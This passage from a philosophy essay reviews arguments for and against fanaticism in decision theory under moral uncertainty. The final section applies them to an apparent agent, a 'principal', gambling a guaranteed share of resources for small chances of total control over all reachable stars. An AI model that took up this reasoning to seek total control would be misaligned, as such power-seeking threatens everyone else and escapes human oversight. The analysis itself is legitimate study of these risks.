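Since every remedy has serious drawbacks, perhaps the principal should simply follow L. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save a life and spending it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would buy the nets. Wilkinson argues that rejecting the long shot has worse implications than accepting it, and tries to show this without assuming that we should maximize expected value.

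He first questions how far we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These errors are a reason for caution, but they don't show which way our intuitions err about much smaller probabilities.

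His argument from scale is stronger. If a 90% chance of 2 units of moral value is better than a sure 1, it should still be better when we multiply both values by the same number. The rule with a ceiling of 100 violates this principle, because it ranks a 90% chance of 2 above a sure 1 but a sure 1,000 above a 90% chance of 2,000. Wilkinson shows that a rule can respect scale and still reject fanaticism only if it is absurdly sensitive to probability. For some pair of probabilities, as close together as we like, the rule must treat an astronomical value at the lower probability as no better than a trivial value at the higher one.

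Rejecting fanaticism can also make our choices depend on ancient history. Under the same capped rule, a 70% chance of adding 100 units is better than a sure 50 if the world contains no other value. If the ancient Egyptians had already contributed 500 units, the sure 50 would be better, even though nothing we do now can change what they contributed.

A rule might avoid this when the past is known but not when it is uncertain. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know less than about Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to rank a risky option above a safe one while unsure how much value that civilization contained, even though they know they would not rank it higher after learning the amount, whatever it was.

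#### Russell's assessment

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the general principles behind the two arguments also count against fanaticism. One is separability, the principle that our ranking of two options shouldn't depend on distant events that neither option affects.

Suppose only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if a coin lands heads on the first toss, 4 if it first lands heads on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

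But we can link X and Y to W with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Both still have the right odds, and together they always create twice as many lives as W. The two pairs therefore have the same result in every case, so neither can be better.

The Indus Valley argument relies on another principle, that one option isn't better than another if nothing we could learn would make it better. If fanaticism is true, some lotteries are better than every one of their possible results. Suppose there are two such lotteries, independent of each other, and one has slightly better prizes. Whatever prize that lottery yields, the prize is not better than the other lottery before it is played. The principle then implies that the lottery with better prizes isn't better, which is absurd.

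Restricted versions of both principles, which avoid these infinite cases, are consistent with fanaticism and can support it. Russell doubts we have good reason to trust them once the general versions have failed. He thinks all the remaining views, including those with bounded utility, are strange, and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

#### Borrowing a solution

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't ask us to accept fanaticism. They expect that whatever solution works for factual uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. If so, fanaticism is a problem for decision theory in general rather than a special objection to maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

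Baker doubts that the solutions transfer so easily, since bounding value, for example, doesn't help a principal with any credence in unbounded theories. He also argues that the problem does count against MEC, because its rivals (externalism about morality, My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament) don't inherit it from decision theory. The rivals' own problems make this comparison less favourable to them. My Favourite Theory can lead to plans that are worse on every theory, and it is reckless whenever the favourite theory is.

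Baker also describes what accepting fanaticism would involve in practice. Research into high-stakes theories would become a top priority, and the search for ever larger infinities would take us from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. We would then have to live by whichever theory dominated, or else constantly act against our own judgment.

Beckstead and Thomas show that such an obsession with infinity follows from recklessness and a few modest assumptions. If some finite payoff is large enough to make a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite payoff must be too. They imagine descendants who could build a finite utopia and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These people would probably still spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and would continue however many times it failed. Even where recklessness supports ordinary actions, the reasons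 are strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life leaves more time for somebody to discover how to make it infinitely good.

### Accepting a small chance of total control

A principal that accepts swamping can still refuse long shots. At 1% credence in L and with K at 10,000, it gives up a guaranteed tenth of all resources only if the chance of total control exceeds 10.9%. It refuses a one-in-a-million chance because the guaranteed tenth is worth far more than that gamble under both L and B.

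The commitment is much more extreme when the safe holding is small compared with what the principal could win. Suppose again that L and B agree on the value of a flourishing civilization around one of the 10²² stars within reach, so that K is about 10²², and that the principal can have that civilization for certain. At 1% credence in L, the principal should give it up for any chance above about one in 10²⁰ of controlling all the stars. Someone certain of L would accept any chance above about one in 10²², so the principal's 99% confidence in B raises the required chance only a hundredfold. A gamble near either threshold would almost certainly leave the principal with nothing.

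Bradley Monton objects to such gambles because people live only once and can't count on their luck averaging out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so if they all maximize expected value, some of their long shots will eventually succeed. This reply doesn't suit gambles for total control, because at most one gambler can end up controlling everything.

The principal would not stop after winning, either. If it were then offered a 99.9% chance of controlling ten times as much, and otherwise nothing, it should stake everything it had just gained. If the offers continued on the devil's terms, it should accept each one, and after 50,000 it would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of controlling anything.
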